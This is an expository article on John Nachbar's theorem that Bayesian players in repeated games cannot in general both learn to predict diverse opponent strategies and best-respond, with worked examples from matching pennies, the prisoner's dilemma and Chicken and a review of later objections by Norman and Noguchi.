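# Nachbar's impossibility theorem: when Bayesian players cannot both predict and best-respond

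## Bayesian learning in repeated games and the Kalai–Lehrer theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. Economists rely heavily on the concept, and a standard defence of it is that people who face each other repeatedly will learn to play an equilibrium. Suppose two players start with their own guesses about each other, revise them sensibly as they watch each other play, and always do what is best given their current expectations. The defence needs an argument that these players will end up in equilibrium, without assuming that their guesses fitted together at the start.

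The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that in many games no beliefs let the players learn to predict every strategy in a pair of suitably diverse sets if each set must also contain a best response to those beliefs. Prediction and best response are compatible, since players in a Nash equilibrium do both. The difficulty is explaining how players come to do both without building equilibrium into their initial beliefs. Nachbar's result rules out one attractive explanation and limits what can be built on a positive theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993.

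### Matching pennies, played for ever

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. If the choices match, Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets −1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. This one-period game is the stage game. In the repeated game, the players play the stage game infinitely many times, and each sees the other's choice after every period. A history is the finite record of play so far, and the path of play is the infinite sequence of actions the players actually take.

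A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action after every history. "Always heads" and "copy the opponent's last choice" are pure strategies, meaning they never randomize. Tossing a fair coin in every period is a strategy, but not a pure one. Each player compares paths of play by weighting later payoffs with a discount factor δ, where 0 ≤ δ < 1, so the payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃, … are worth u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … in total. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the current period, and a player with δ close to 1 is patient.

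Each player has a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using, and revises it by Bayes's rule as play goes on. A best response is a strategy that maximizes expected discounted payoff given the belief. The model needs no separate assumption about learning because, as Nachbar explained in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), the working version of his 1997 article, a player who picks a best response at the start will still be playing a best response to the revised belief after any history that the player's belief and strategy allowed for. For any discount factor, repeated matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin in every period, whatever has happened before.

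A probability distribution over an opponent's strategies can be represented by a single strategy that plays each action with its forecast probability. Suppose Player 1 thinks it equally likely that Player 2 always plays heads and that Player 2 tosses a fair coin each time. Player 1's forecast for the first period is heads with probability 3/4. If Player 2 plays heads, Bayes's rule raises the probability of "always heads" to 2/3 and the forecast to 5/6. After ten heads in a row, the forecast is about 0.9995. A single tails rules out "always heads", and from then on the forecast is 1/2.

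Player 2 could use those forecasts as a strategy, playing heads with probability 3/4 at first, with probability 5/6 after one heads, and so on, and tossing a fair coin in every round after the first tails. This randomizing strategy yields the same probabilities for every course of play as the original belief, no matter what Player 1 does. Kuhn's theorem, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved for finite games and Robert Aumann extended to repeated ones, guarantees such a strategy for every belief. Nachbar's encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* concludes that a rule for forecasting an opponent is mathematically the same as a strategy for that opponent.

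### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's paper, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, contains two results that together make up the theorem. The first concerns prediction. A player learns to predict if forecasts along the path of play become nearly as good as they would be if the player knew the opponent's strategy. More exactly, for any number of periods and any margin of error, there is a date after which the player's probability for each possible continuation of that length is always within the margin of the true probability. If the opponent chooses actions by tossing a coin, for example, the player learns the probability of each action but still cannot foresee which one the opponent will take.

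Kalai and Lehrer showed that absolute continuity is enough for this. It requires that every set of paths with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under the player's belief. This is awkward to check directly, but it holds whenever the belief has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

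A short calculation shows why even a minute probability on the truth is enough to make Player 1's forecasts accurate eventually. Suppose Player 1 assigns probability ε to Player 2's actual strategy. Then Player 1's belief assigns the history so far at least ε times its true probability, so the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assigned one is at most ln(1/ε). The expected value of that logarithm equals the sum of the expected errors in Player 1's forecasts over all periods so far, with error measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). The total expected error over the infinite game is therefore also at most ln(1/ε), so the errors must tend to zero. If ε is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. In matching pennies, a forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so Player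 1 can expect fewer than 700 such misses in the infinite game.

A grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary for prediction. Suppose a player believes that the opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Any particular bias has probability zero under this belief, and even absolute continuity fails. If the opponent does toss such a coin, the player still learns its bias from the observed frequency of heads.

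The second result adds optimization. Each player plays a best response to an updated belief, but these beliefs become accurate only along the path of play. Player 1 may be badly wrong forever about how Player 2 would react to a move that Player 1 never makes, so Player 1's strategy may not be close to a best response to Player 2's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by altering the strategies in their proof. After histories that never occur, they replaced what each player would actually do with what the other expects that player to do. The altered strategies are approximately in equilibrium and produce nearly the same path. So if both players optimize and learn to predict, their play comes to resemble the path of a Nash equilibrium, although their actual strategies need not form one.

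The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium of the repeated game the players approach, and there may be a great many. Players with δ = 0 can follow any sequence of stage-game equilibria. Patient players typically have even more possibilities, by the folk theorem, a family of results on how much behaviour the threat of future punishment can sustain. Repeated matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so there the theorem predicts that, if its conditions hold, both players end up choosing heads or tails with equal probability in each period.

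### A set that contains its own best responses

The theorem explains something only if each player's belief has a grain of truth for some reason other than luck. The opponent plays a best response to their own belief. Ideally, then, there would be a set of strategies such that a player who expects the opponent's strategy to be in the set, whatever probabilities the player assigns to its members, also has a best response in the set. If such a set were countable, and both players gave positive probability to every strategy in it and chose their best responses from it, their beliefs would automatically have a grain of truth.

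Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a set of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Strategy t is to cooperate for the first t periods as long as the opponent does, and to defect forever once those periods are over or the opponent has defected. The set contains strategy t for every t = 0, 1, 2, …, and also the strategy of cooperating for as long as the opponent does, with no time limit.

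Suppose a player is certain that the opponent's strategy is in this set. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect in every later period, so the player's best reply is to defect too, earning 1 per period instead of 0. The player therefore only has to decide how long to cooperate while neither has defected. Every choice, including cooperating forever, gives a strategy in the set, so the set always contains a best response, whatever the player's prior.

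The best strategy depends on the player's belief. With δ = 0.6, a player who is sure that the opponent's strategy has no end date gets 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 by cooperating forever and 5 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5 by defecting at once. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating soon will want to stop sooner. Leike and colleagues describe the player as cooperating until the probability of a defection in the period after next passes a threshold that depends on how the player discounts the future.

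If both beliefs give some probability to every strategy in the set, the Kalai–Lehrer theorem applies, and the players either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some date on. Permanent cooperation is not an equilibrium of the stage game, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the example shows why the theorem must be stated in terms of equilibria of the repeated game. If the players cooperate forever, neither learns whether the other would have punished a defection.

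The example is fragile. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last action. Leike and colleagues remark that adding it to the set destroys the property, because best responses then fall outside. The payoffs above make this easy to check. Against an opponent known to play tit-for-tat, no strategy in the enlarged set is worth more than 7.5 when δ = 0.6, which is the value of steady cooperation. Alternating between defection and cooperation brings in 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 7.8. A player who gives tit-for-tat a probability of 98 percent therefore does better by alternating than by using anything in the set, however badly alternating turns out in the other 2 percent of cases. (With δ above 2/3, steady cooperation would beat alternating against tit-for-tat, so this particular way out of the set depends on the numbers.)

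If alternation were added to the set as well, players would have to allow for opponents who alternate, and the best responses to beliefs about those opponents might again lie outside the set. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is trying to predict.

### Why a player cannot expect everything

No belief lets a player learn every strategy that an opponent might use, so a player cannot simply start with such a belief instead of adding strategies one at a time. This limit does not depend on payoffs or optimization, and it applies to every forecasting method, Bayesian or not.

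A forecasting rule turns each history into a probability that the opponent plays heads in the next period. For any such rule, we can define an opponent's strategy that plays heads after every history where the forecast probability of heads is 1/2 or less, and tails after every other history. This is a valid pure strategy because it specifies an action after every history, and against it the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every period. By Kuhn's theorem, every belief about the opponent's strategy is equivalent to a forecasting rule, so for every belief there is a strategy that the player will never learn to predict.

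The belief from the matching pennies example, split evenly between "always heads" and a fair coin, shows how simple the unlearnable opponent can be. The first forecast is 3/4 for heads, so the opponent plays tails. That rules out "always heads", so every later forecast is 1/2, and the opponent plays heads in every period from then on. Player 1 keeps believing in a fair coin, even though every forecast follows from Bayes's rule. A richer belief would let Player 1 learn to predict this opponent, but the same construction applied to that belief produces another opponent that Player 1 cannot learn to predict.

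Nachbar's informal explanation for the failure is that there are only countably many finite histories for a player to learn from, but uncountably many ways play could continue.

Statisticians met the problem before game theorists did. They asked whether a forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, meaning that in the long run rain falls on, for example, 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no Bayesian forecaster can be, by constructing a process in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. Philip Dawid, in a comment in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, gave the argument in the form that later authors repeat. Belot's version, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, has snow fall exactly on the days when its forecast probability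 is below one half. Belot also proved that, for any forecasting system, the sequences on which it stays calibrated form a topologically negligible set.

Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction, a phrase Sterkenburg quotes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the core of the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Putnam's version adds that if the forecasting method is computable, so is the sequence that defeats it. This matters for games because a machine could then play the unlearnable opponent's strategy.

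Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes, and who hides each forecast until the outcome is known, can almost surely pass any given set of statistical tests. A Bayesian player in a repeated game cannot randomize forecasts this way, because the player's belief fixes every forecast as a function of the history.

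In *Belief Learning*, Nachbar describes his 2005 theorem as a game-theoretic version of Dawid's result. The problem is more pressing in games than in weather forecasting. Weather that responds to the forecast is a mathematical device that a meteorologist can reasonably ignore, but Player 2 in matching pennies has a motive to do the opposite of what Player 1 predicts. If Player 1 cares only about the current period and thinks heads more likely than tails, Player 1 plays heads, and Player 2 wins by playing tails, as the unlearnable strategy prescribes.

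Every player must therefore fail to allow for some strategies, and the Kalai–Lehrer theorem helps only if the opponent's actual strategy is one the player can learn to predict. The end-date strategies in the prisoner's dilemma meet that requirement, but they exclude even a strategy as ordinary as tit-for-tat. This raises the question of which sets of strategies players can allow for while their own best responses stay within those sets.

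## The 1997 theorem and why it holds

Nachbar's 1997 article proves that in many games, no reasonably varied pair of sets has that property. A small example from its working version shows why.

### Three strategies for matching pennies

Suppose each player in repeated matching pennies is certain that the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or tossing a fair coin each period. Each player gives each strategy a probability of 1/3, although any positive probabilities would do. With these beliefs, a player can learn to predict all three. If Player 2 opens with heads, Player 1 rules out "always tails" and raises the probability of heads next period from 1/2 to 5/6. After three heads in a row, that probability is 17/18.

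A player who can forecast this well should act on the forecasts. Player 1, who wins by matching, can play anything in the first period and then copy Player 2's first action for as long as Player 2 repeats it. With probability 2/3, Player 2 has a constant strategy and Player 1 wins every period from the second on. Against the coin, Player 1 breaks even on average. Copying therefore has an expected payoff of 2/3 per period after the first, whereas "always heads", "always tails" and the fair coin each have an expected payoff of 0. So none of the three strategies the players consider possible is a best response to their beliefs.

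So both players choose strategies that the other has ruled out, and their forecasts can then stay wrong forever. Suppose both open with heads. Player 2, who wins by choosing differently, expects more heads and switches to tails. Player 1 also expects more heads, stays with heads, and loses. Having seen heads and then tails, Player 1 is certain that Player 2 is tossing a fair coin. Every action has an expected payoff of 0 against a fair coin, so heads is still a best response, and Player 1 keeps playing it. Player 2 sees only heads and plays tails forever. Player 1 loses every period after the first and never revises the forecast of 1/2, because a fair coin can produce any finite run of tails.

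The problem also arises when the players have common interests. Suppose they hold the same beliefs, but both get 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ. If Player 1 opens with heads and Player 2 with tails, each switches to what the other has just played, so their choices differ again. Both are now certain that the other is choosing by tossing a coin, and both are willing to repeat their last choice forever.

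Neither outcome is inevitable. In matching pennies, Player 1 is indifferent and so could choose by tossing a coin. Player 2 would eventually see tails, become indifferent too, and might do the same. Nachbar claims only that optimization does not exclude the bad outcomes, and does not estimate how likely they are.

### Which sets count as diverse

Larger sets of strategies might do better than a set of three. To cover them, Nachbar gave each player a subset of strategies, which the 1997 paper calls conventional strategies. Players choose a conventional strategy if one is a best response, but may choose any other strategy if none is. Nachbar then asked for two properties. Learnability requires that the players learn to predict the path of play whenever both use strategies from their subsets. Consistency requires that each player's subset contain a best response to that player's belief. If both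 properties held, optimizing players would choose from the subsets, and the Kalai–Lehrer theorem would apply to them.

Subsets picked to fit together can easily satisfy both properties, so Nachbar added a diversity condition called neutrality. This condition has five parts and applies to the rule that assigns subsets to games.

- The subsets do not depend on the payoffs or the discount factor. A rule that used payoffs could tailor the subsets to an equilibrium of the particular game. Nachbar grants that payoffs might be a good reason to exclude strategies that are never worth playing, but the argument does not turn on those.
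- The rule is symmetric. It applies the same criteria to both players, and the names of the actions make no difference.
- A subset that contains a strategy also contains its relabelled versions, such as the strategy that plays tails whenever the original plays heads. Relabelling adds only a few lines to a computer program. A player who could learn to predict the original but never noticed the relabelled version would be thick-headed, in Nachbar's word, and hardly cautious.
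- Giving a player more actions does not shrink that player's subset.
- For every randomizing strategy in a subset, the subset also contains a pure strategy that only ever takes actions the randomizing strategy might take. The reason is simplicity. One such pure strategy ranks the actions and always takes the highest-ranked one that the randomizing strategy allows, which is less complicated than randomizing among them.

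Relabelling may turn several actions into one. In a game with the actions heads and tails, replacing every action with heads turns any strategy into "always heads", and the same works for tails, so every subset that meets the condition contains both "always heads" and "always tails". The three strategies in the example meet the condition, as do most sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies that ignore the history, all that depend only on the last few periods, or all that a computer program can carry out.

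### The theorem and its two cases

An action is weakly dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Nachbar's theorem concerns stage games in which neither player has such an action. If the players are sufficiently impatient, then for any subsets that meet the diversity condition, no beliefs satisfy both learnability and consistency. If the stage game also satisfies a condition on payoffs called Assumption M, the same is true however patient the players are. When both players have the same number of actions, the conflict arises for each of them; otherwise the proof establishes it for the player with fewer actions. Nachbar states the consequence loosely in the abstract of the published article, writing that with neutral beliefs, each player will choose a strategy that "his opponent was certain would not be ...".

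The theorem has to exclude weakly dominant actions. If an impatient player has one, playing it in every period is a best response to any belief, and a diverse subset always contains that constant strategy. The theorem therefore does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant.

For each action a of Player 1, let r(a) be the reply by Player 2 that maximizes Player 1's regret, which is the gap between the best payoff Player 1 could have had against that reply and the payoff from a. Player 1's minmax payoff is the lowest expected payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1 when Player 1 knows Player 2's mixed action and responds optimally. Under Assumption M, Player 1's payoff from playing a against r(a) is below the minmax payoff for every action a, and the same holds for Player 2. In matching pennies, the payoff from playing either action against r(a) is −1 and the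 minmax payoff is 0. Rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes (in which two people want to meet but prefer different places) and various coordination games also satisfy the assumption.

The game of Chicken shows why the theorem needs Assumption M when players are patient. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose both always swerve. Player 1 would gain in any single period by going straight, but may believe that Player 2 would then go straight for ever. If the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, getting 2 in every period is worth at least as much as getting 3 once and 1 in every later period, so Player 1 keeps swerving. Player 1 predicts Player 2's actual moves perfectly and, by always swerving, never tests the belief about how Player 2 would respond to going straight.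 Assumption M fails here because the minmax payoff is 1, less than the 2 that Player 1 receives. The problem disappears when players are impatient enough, because later punishment then hardly matters to them. For these payoffs, Nachbar's proof works for any δ below 1/4.

### The evil twin

For any pure strategy s in Player 1's subset, we define a strategy for Player 2 that, after every history, chooses the action that would make Player 1 most regret playing what s prescribes. In matching pennies, this strategy plays tails whenever s plays heads, and heads whenever s plays tails.

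Such a strategy is called an evil twin of s. A strategy is an evil twin of s if Player 1, having learned to predict it, would find s suboptimal. Nachbar (2003) introduced the term in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, the discussion paper that became the 2005 article. This condition is stronger than s not being a best response to the strategy. In Chicken, for example, "always swerve" is not a best response to "always swerve", but a patient player can perfectly predict an opponent who always swerves and still see no reason to change.

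Player 2's subset must contain the twin. By symmetry it contains a counterpart of s, and relabelling the actions of that counterpart produces the twin. (If the players have different numbers of actions, this step needs Player 2 to have at least as many as Player 1, and it uses the requirement that extra actions do not shrink a subset.)

Both s and its twin now belong to the subsets, so learnability applies to them. If the players used these two strategies against each other, Player 1 would eventually become nearly certain of what would happen over the next 20 periods, or even the next 200, and in matching pennies would lose every one of them.

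Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that Player 1 is 95 percent confident of losing each of the next 20 periods. To be as generous to s as possible, assume that Player 1 wins all 20 in the remaining 5 percent of cases, and wins every period after the twentieth in any case. The first 20 periods carry a share 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 of the total discounted weight. The expected average payoff from continuing with s is then at most

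0.88 × (0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1) + 0.12 × 1 ≈ −0.67.

Tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0, so Player 1 should abandon s. A more patient player must predict further ahead. With δ = 0.99, being 95 percent sure of the next 20 periods would not be enough to show that s is not a best response, but being equally sure of the next 75 would. Learnability lets Player 1 predict any number of periods ahead, so the argument works for every δ below 1. If Player 1 is impatient enough, predicting the next period is sufficient, and Assumption M is unnecessary.

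The argument shows that s is not a best response at the start of the game, even if Player 2 never plays the twin and Player 1 thinks the twin very unlikely. Learnability requires Player 1's belief to give positive probability to every finite history that s and the twin would produce together. Player 1 therefore thinks the game could reach a point where continuing with s is clearly a mistake. A strategy that avoided that mistake but otherwise matched s would have a higher expected payoff from the start. Since s could be any pure strategy in the subset, the subset contains no pure best response.

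In some games a strategy's evil twin is the strategy itself. Nachbar gives an example in which each player chooses X or Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets 10 and the other gets 9; if both choose X they get 0, and if both choose Y they get 1. Whichever action a player chooses, they regret it most when the opponent chooses the same one, so every pure strategy is its own evil twin. A player who has chosen a pure best response therefore cannot learn to predict an opponent who uses the same strategy. One might require, as part of rationality, that players treat whatever is optimal for themselves as something the opponent might do. If that means being able to learn to predict it, no belief in this game meets the requirement.

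### Randomizing strategies

Randomizing does not solve the problem, because it is not optimal against a predictable opponent. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, including any evil twin, but a player who has learned to predict "always heads" can do much better.

Nachbar dealt with randomizing strategies by proving that if one of them is a best response, so is every pure strategy that only takes actions the randomizing strategy might take. Intuitively, randomizing is optimal only if the player is indifferent among the actions involved. So if a randomizing strategy in the subset were a best response, the pure strategy that the diversity condition adds alongside it would be one too. But that pure strategy has an evil twin in the opponent's subset, so it cannot be a best response, and neither can the randomizing strategy.

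This step requires players to discount future payoffs. Suppose a player chooses between Left, with a payoff of 0, and Right, with a payoff of 1, and cares only about the long-run average. Playing Left with probability 1/2ᵗ after t periods is optimal, because the expected number of Lefts in the infinite game is 2. A player who always plays Left takes only actions that this strategy might take, but gets an average payoff of 0. The step also requires exact best responses. In 2005, Nachbar extended the general result to players who randomize and only approximately optimize.

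The theorem does not require players to carry out pure strategies perfectly. The conclusion still holds if every strategy in the subsets must include some chance of error, as long as that chance is small enough.

### Why a larger set does not help

Suppose each player believes that the other's strategy depends only on the last k periods. According to *Belief Learning*, these strategies are learnable and diverse, but a best response requires a memory of more than k periods. The player has to work out which of many strategies the opponent is using, and the evidence accumulates over the whole game. If the player allows for opponents with longer memories, the best response requires an even longer memory.

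Zame and Nachbar (1996) note in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every strategy a finite automaton (roughly, a computer with a fixed amount of memory) can play has a best response that a finite automaton can also play. This is consistent with the theorem because it concerns a player who already knows the opponent's strategy. The beliefs in the theorem spread probability over many strategies, and the best response must adapt to whichever one the evidence favours.

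The natural limit of this process is the set of all computable pure strategies, meaning those that a program can carry out on a Turing machine, a computer with unlimited memory. Because there are only countably many programs, a belief can give positive probability to every computable pure strategy, which makes the set learnable. The set also meets the diversity condition. Nachbar concluded that a player with such a belief has no computable best response in the games the theorem covers when the payoffs and discount factor are rational. Every computable pure strategy falls short of the optimum by more than some fixed margin after at least one history that the player considers possible.

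Such a belief cannot itself be computable. If a program could list the strategies with their probabilities, another program could use the list to play almost optimally, which the theorem rules out. After each history, the second program would approximately update the probabilities and search for the best plan over a long but finite horizon, beyond which discounting makes payoffs unimportant.

A diagonal argument leads to the same conclusion directly. For any computable list of programs that always return an action, there is a strategy that, after t periods, runs program number t on the history and takes a different action. This strategy is computable but differs from every strategy on the list. Therefore, no program can produce a complete list of the computable strategies, even though there are only countably many.

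If the players are computers, their beliefs must be computable. They can then approximately optimize, but their beliefs necessarily omit some computable strategies. If the strategies they allow for are pure and meet the diversity condition, at least one player must again use a strategy outside that set to play almost optimally. If players instead allow for every strategy, computable or not, the set contains a best response, but learnability fails because no belief lets a player learn to predict every opponent.

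### Why equilibrium beliefs escape the theorem

Suppose each player in matching pennies is certain that the other tosses a fair coin in every period, and each subset contains only this strategy. Both players' forecasts are correct from the start, and each player's coin toss is a best response to the other's, so learnability and consistency both hold. The theorem does not apply, because a subset containing only the coin toss is not diverse. The same is true of any Nash equilibrium in the games the theorem covers, if each subset contains only the equilibrium strategy and each player is certain of what the other will do. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, calls such an equilibrium trivially learnable and consistent, and adds that it presupposes a great deal of coordination in the players' beliefs.

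Even slight doubt that Player 2 is tossing a coin can make tossing a coin suboptimal for Player 1. The diversity condition would add "always heads" and "always tails" to the subsets. Suppose Player 1 gives each of them a probability of 1 percent and the coin the remaining 98 percent. If Player 2 opens with heads, Player 1's forecast of heads rises to 0.51, and Player 1 now strictly prefers heads to tossing a coin. With beliefs confined to these three strategies, the coin toss is a best response only if both constant strategies have zero probability. Both players can therefore toss coins and be optimizing only if their beliefs are already in equilibrium before the first move.

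Nachbar concluded that if players are both to optimize and to predict, "substantial equilibration must occur" before they start learning from each other's play. The 2003 version of the later paper is more exact about how much. Beliefs must exclude simple variants of strategies that they include, and which variants they must exclude depends on the game. They need not exclude everything except the opponent's actual strategy, as they do in the coin-tossing equilibrium.

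## The 2005 theorem and the objections to its conditions

The 1997 theorem left open whether the conflict also arises for players who both randomize and accept strategies that are only nearly optimal. If it did not, slightly imperfect players could learn where perfect ones could not. The 2005 theorem shows that the conflict arises for these players too.

### Learnability, diversity and consistency

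In the games the theorem covers, no pair of strategy subsets is learnable, diverse and consistent at once, whatever the players believe. Nachbar adjusted all three conditions.

The learnability condition is now weaker. A player's forecasts for the next period must become accurate in a set of periods whose share of all periods tends to one, so the player may keep making bad forecasts forever in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The proof needs even less, only a single date from which the player accurately forecasts a long enough stretch of play.

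Consistency now requires that, for every ε > 0, each subset contain a strategy that is within ε of optimal after every history the player considers possible. Judging strategies only from the start of the game would be too lenient. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after period 100 carries less than 0.003 percent of the total weight, so a strategy could be far from optimal from then on and still count as nearly optimal overall.

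The diversity condition, CSP, stands for caution, symmetry and pure strategies. Norman restates it in two parts. The first part requires that, for any pure strategy in Player 1's subset and any rule that translates Player 1's actions into Player 2's actions, Player 2's subset contains a pure strategy that makes the translated choice in almost every period when the two strategies meet. The same must hold with the players reversed. This puts the evil twin in the opponent's subset. The second part requires that, for some fixed ξ > 0, every strategy in a subset has a pure counterpart in the same subset that takes only actions the original plays with probability above ξ.

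CSP applies to one pair of subsets in one game, whereas neutrality applies to a rule that assigns subsets to all games. CSP is weaker than neutrality in most respects, but it adds the requirement that the same ξ work for every strategy and every history. Nachbar knew of no interesting case where this extra requirement matters.

### Randomizing and nearly optimizing

The new step in the proof turns a nearly optimal randomizing strategy into a nearly optimal pure one. Suppose that σ is within ε of the optimum after every history the player considers possible, and that after one such history it plays heads with probability above ξ. Let L be what the player would lose, compared with the best plan, by playing heads now and returning to σ afterwards. The other actions cannot beat the best plan, so σ loses at least ξL. But σ loses at most ε, so L is at most ε/ξ.

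A pure strategy that always takes actions of this kind can lose that much in every period. Discounting the losses gives a total of at most

ε/ξ + δε/ξ + δ²ε/ξ + … = ε/((1 − δ)ξ).

CSP guarantees that the subset contains such a pure strategy. But that strategy has an evil twin, so after some history it must fall short of the optimum by a definite amount. If ε is small enough, the two statements contradict each other, so σ cannot be within ε of the optimum.

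Matching pennies shows how large the shortfall is. One of the two actions always has a probability of at least 1/2, so if the subset contains the pure strategy that always takes the likelier action, we can set ξ = 0.4. A player who has learned to predict an evil twin expects to lose 1 in every period and could get 0 by tossing a coin, so the pure strategy falls short by nearly 1/(1 − δ) in total. The factors of 1 − δ cancel, and no strategy in the subset can keep its total shortfall over the whole game below 0.4. Spread evenly over the periods, that total is 0.04 per period when δ = 0.9 and 0.004 when δ = 0.99, so the theorem rules out less for patient players if they measure their mistakes per period.

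### Which games the theorem covers

For sufficiently impatient players, the theorem again requires only that neither has a weakly dominant action. For players of any patience, it requires that each player's pure maxmin payoff, the most the player can guarantee with a single non-random action, be below the minmax payoff. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. In a battle of the sexes where a player gets 2 for meeting at the preferred place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting, they are 0 and 2/3. This condition is slightly weaker than Assumption M because the evil twin may now choose the reply that gives the player the lowest payoff, even if another reply would cause more regret.

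Neither part of the theorem applies to games with a weakly dominant action. As before, impatient players can repeat that action. The payoff condition for patient players fails because the action guarantees at least the minmax payoff. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the guaranteed payoff and the minmax payoff are both 1.

Nachbar left open whether the theorem needs the payoff condition when players are patient. The evil twin argument used in the proof fails for patient drivers in Chicken, but this does not show that learnable, diverse and consistent subsets exist there. Nachbar knew of no example of such subsets in any game without weakly dominant actions.

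### Predicting play that no optimizer would produce

Learnability requires players to predict play under every pair of strategies from the subsets, including pairs that optimizing players would never use. Norman objects that only optimal play needs to be learnable. Suppose both players get 2 if Player 1 chooses heads and Player 2 tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they choose the same action. If Player 1 always plays heads, the evil twin, as Player 2, also always plays heads. Both players then get 0 every time, so Norman calls this twin "evil not only to his twin, but also to himself". Players who optimize and predict well would never produce this path, so Norman sees no need for it to be learnable.

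Norman therefore requires only that players learn to predict the path that their own nearly optimal strategies generate. If they do, and their strategies remain nearly optimal, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. A conflict remains only in games where the evil twin can also be optimizing. To identify those games, Norman recalculates the pure maxmin payoff, letting the opponent use only best responses to the player's action. In the game above, this raises the maxmin payoff from 0 to 2, which exceeds the minmax payoff of 2/3. In matching pennies it stays at −1, because the worst reply for Player 1 is the best one for Player 2. Norman proves that the impossibility persists in games like matching pennies if the players are impatient enough. In all games that meet Nachbar's payoff condition, the impossibility also persists at any level of patience if every nearly optimal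 pair of strategies in the subsets gives every action positive probability after every history.

One of Norman's positive examples concerns coordination games in which both players know that strategies depend on at most the last κ periods, and each starts with a uniform belief over all such strategies. In the simplest case, both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and δ = 0. Suppose they toss coins until they match and then repeat that choice for ever. A player with the uniform belief forecasts heads with probability 1/2 whenever the recent history is new to that player. If the first match comes within κ periods, every recent history is new until the last κ periods are all matches, so any action is optimal up to then. After that, each player sees the other repeat the same choice and forecasts it with a probability that rises towards 1, so both have optimized throughout. With κ = 10,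 the chance that they fail to match in time is less than one in a thousand.

This falls short of consistency in Nachbar's sense, which Norman's proposition claims. Each player also considers it possible that the two will miss each other in the same way hundreds of times in a row. After such a history, the player could predict the opponent's next choice almost perfectly, so tossing a coin would be a mistake. The uniform belief makes every strategy with that memory learnable, so Nachbar's theorem applies and rules out consistency for small ε. Norman's proof assumes that, if κ is large enough, the set contains a nearly optimal response after every history the player considers possible, but the theorem rules this out here. The example does support the weaker claim that the players' strategies can be optimal along the paths they are likely to produce, which is enough for convergence.

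Norman's other example comes from Alvaro Sandroni, who studied coordination games with one outcome that is best for both players. For suitable discount factors, players who believe strongly enough in reciprocity find it optimal to always cooperate, and come to expect each other to cooperate. Norman acknowledges that this belief is tailored to the game by calling it "smart", in contrast to the "dumb" uniform belief.

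Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, argues that learnability is too strong for a different reason. Nachbar's definition requires Player 1 to be able to predict every strategy in Player 2's subset, no matter which strategy Player 1 uses from its own subset. Convergence only requires Player 1 to predict Player 2's actual strategy while playing its own actual strategy. The stronger requirement makes sense if players must form their beliefs before working out what to do, but players who fail to meet it may still predict each other correctly.

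Noguchi supports this with a construction in which a player forecasts from a provisional hypothesis about the opponent and tests it against the observed frequencies of actions. If the hypothesis fails, the recent history determines its replacement. Players optimize only approximately and give every action some small probability, so any hypothesis may eventually come up, including hypotheses that together approximate an equilibrium. Once the players hold such hypotheses, failed tests eventually stop. The procedure turns histories into forecasts, so it is equivalent to a Bayesian belief.

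Noguchi shows that, for any ε > 0 and any limit on patience below 1, beliefs of this kind lead almost surely to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the stage game, as long as the players' departures from exact optimization are small enough. Players need not know each other's payoffs. The beliefs can also be chosen to predict, within ε, everything that any given pair of beliefs can learn to predict. So for any learnable subsets that satisfy CSP, some beliefs approximately learn those subsets and lead to approximate equilibrium. Nachbar's theorem still holds, and the players' actual strategies do not both belong to the subsets.

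### Should prudent beliefs ignore payoffs?

Like neutrality, CSP ignores payoffs, so it can require players to allow for strategies that no sensible opponent would use. Nachbar conceded that this might be too strong. Of the three conditions, he was most willing to reconsider diversity, because he found consistency too attractive to give up and thought that beliefs should be built from strategies the player can learn. A convincing theory of how people form beliefs would take payoffs into account, and a prudent player might then violate CSP. Nachbar had no such theory and defended the condition as a natural benchmark.

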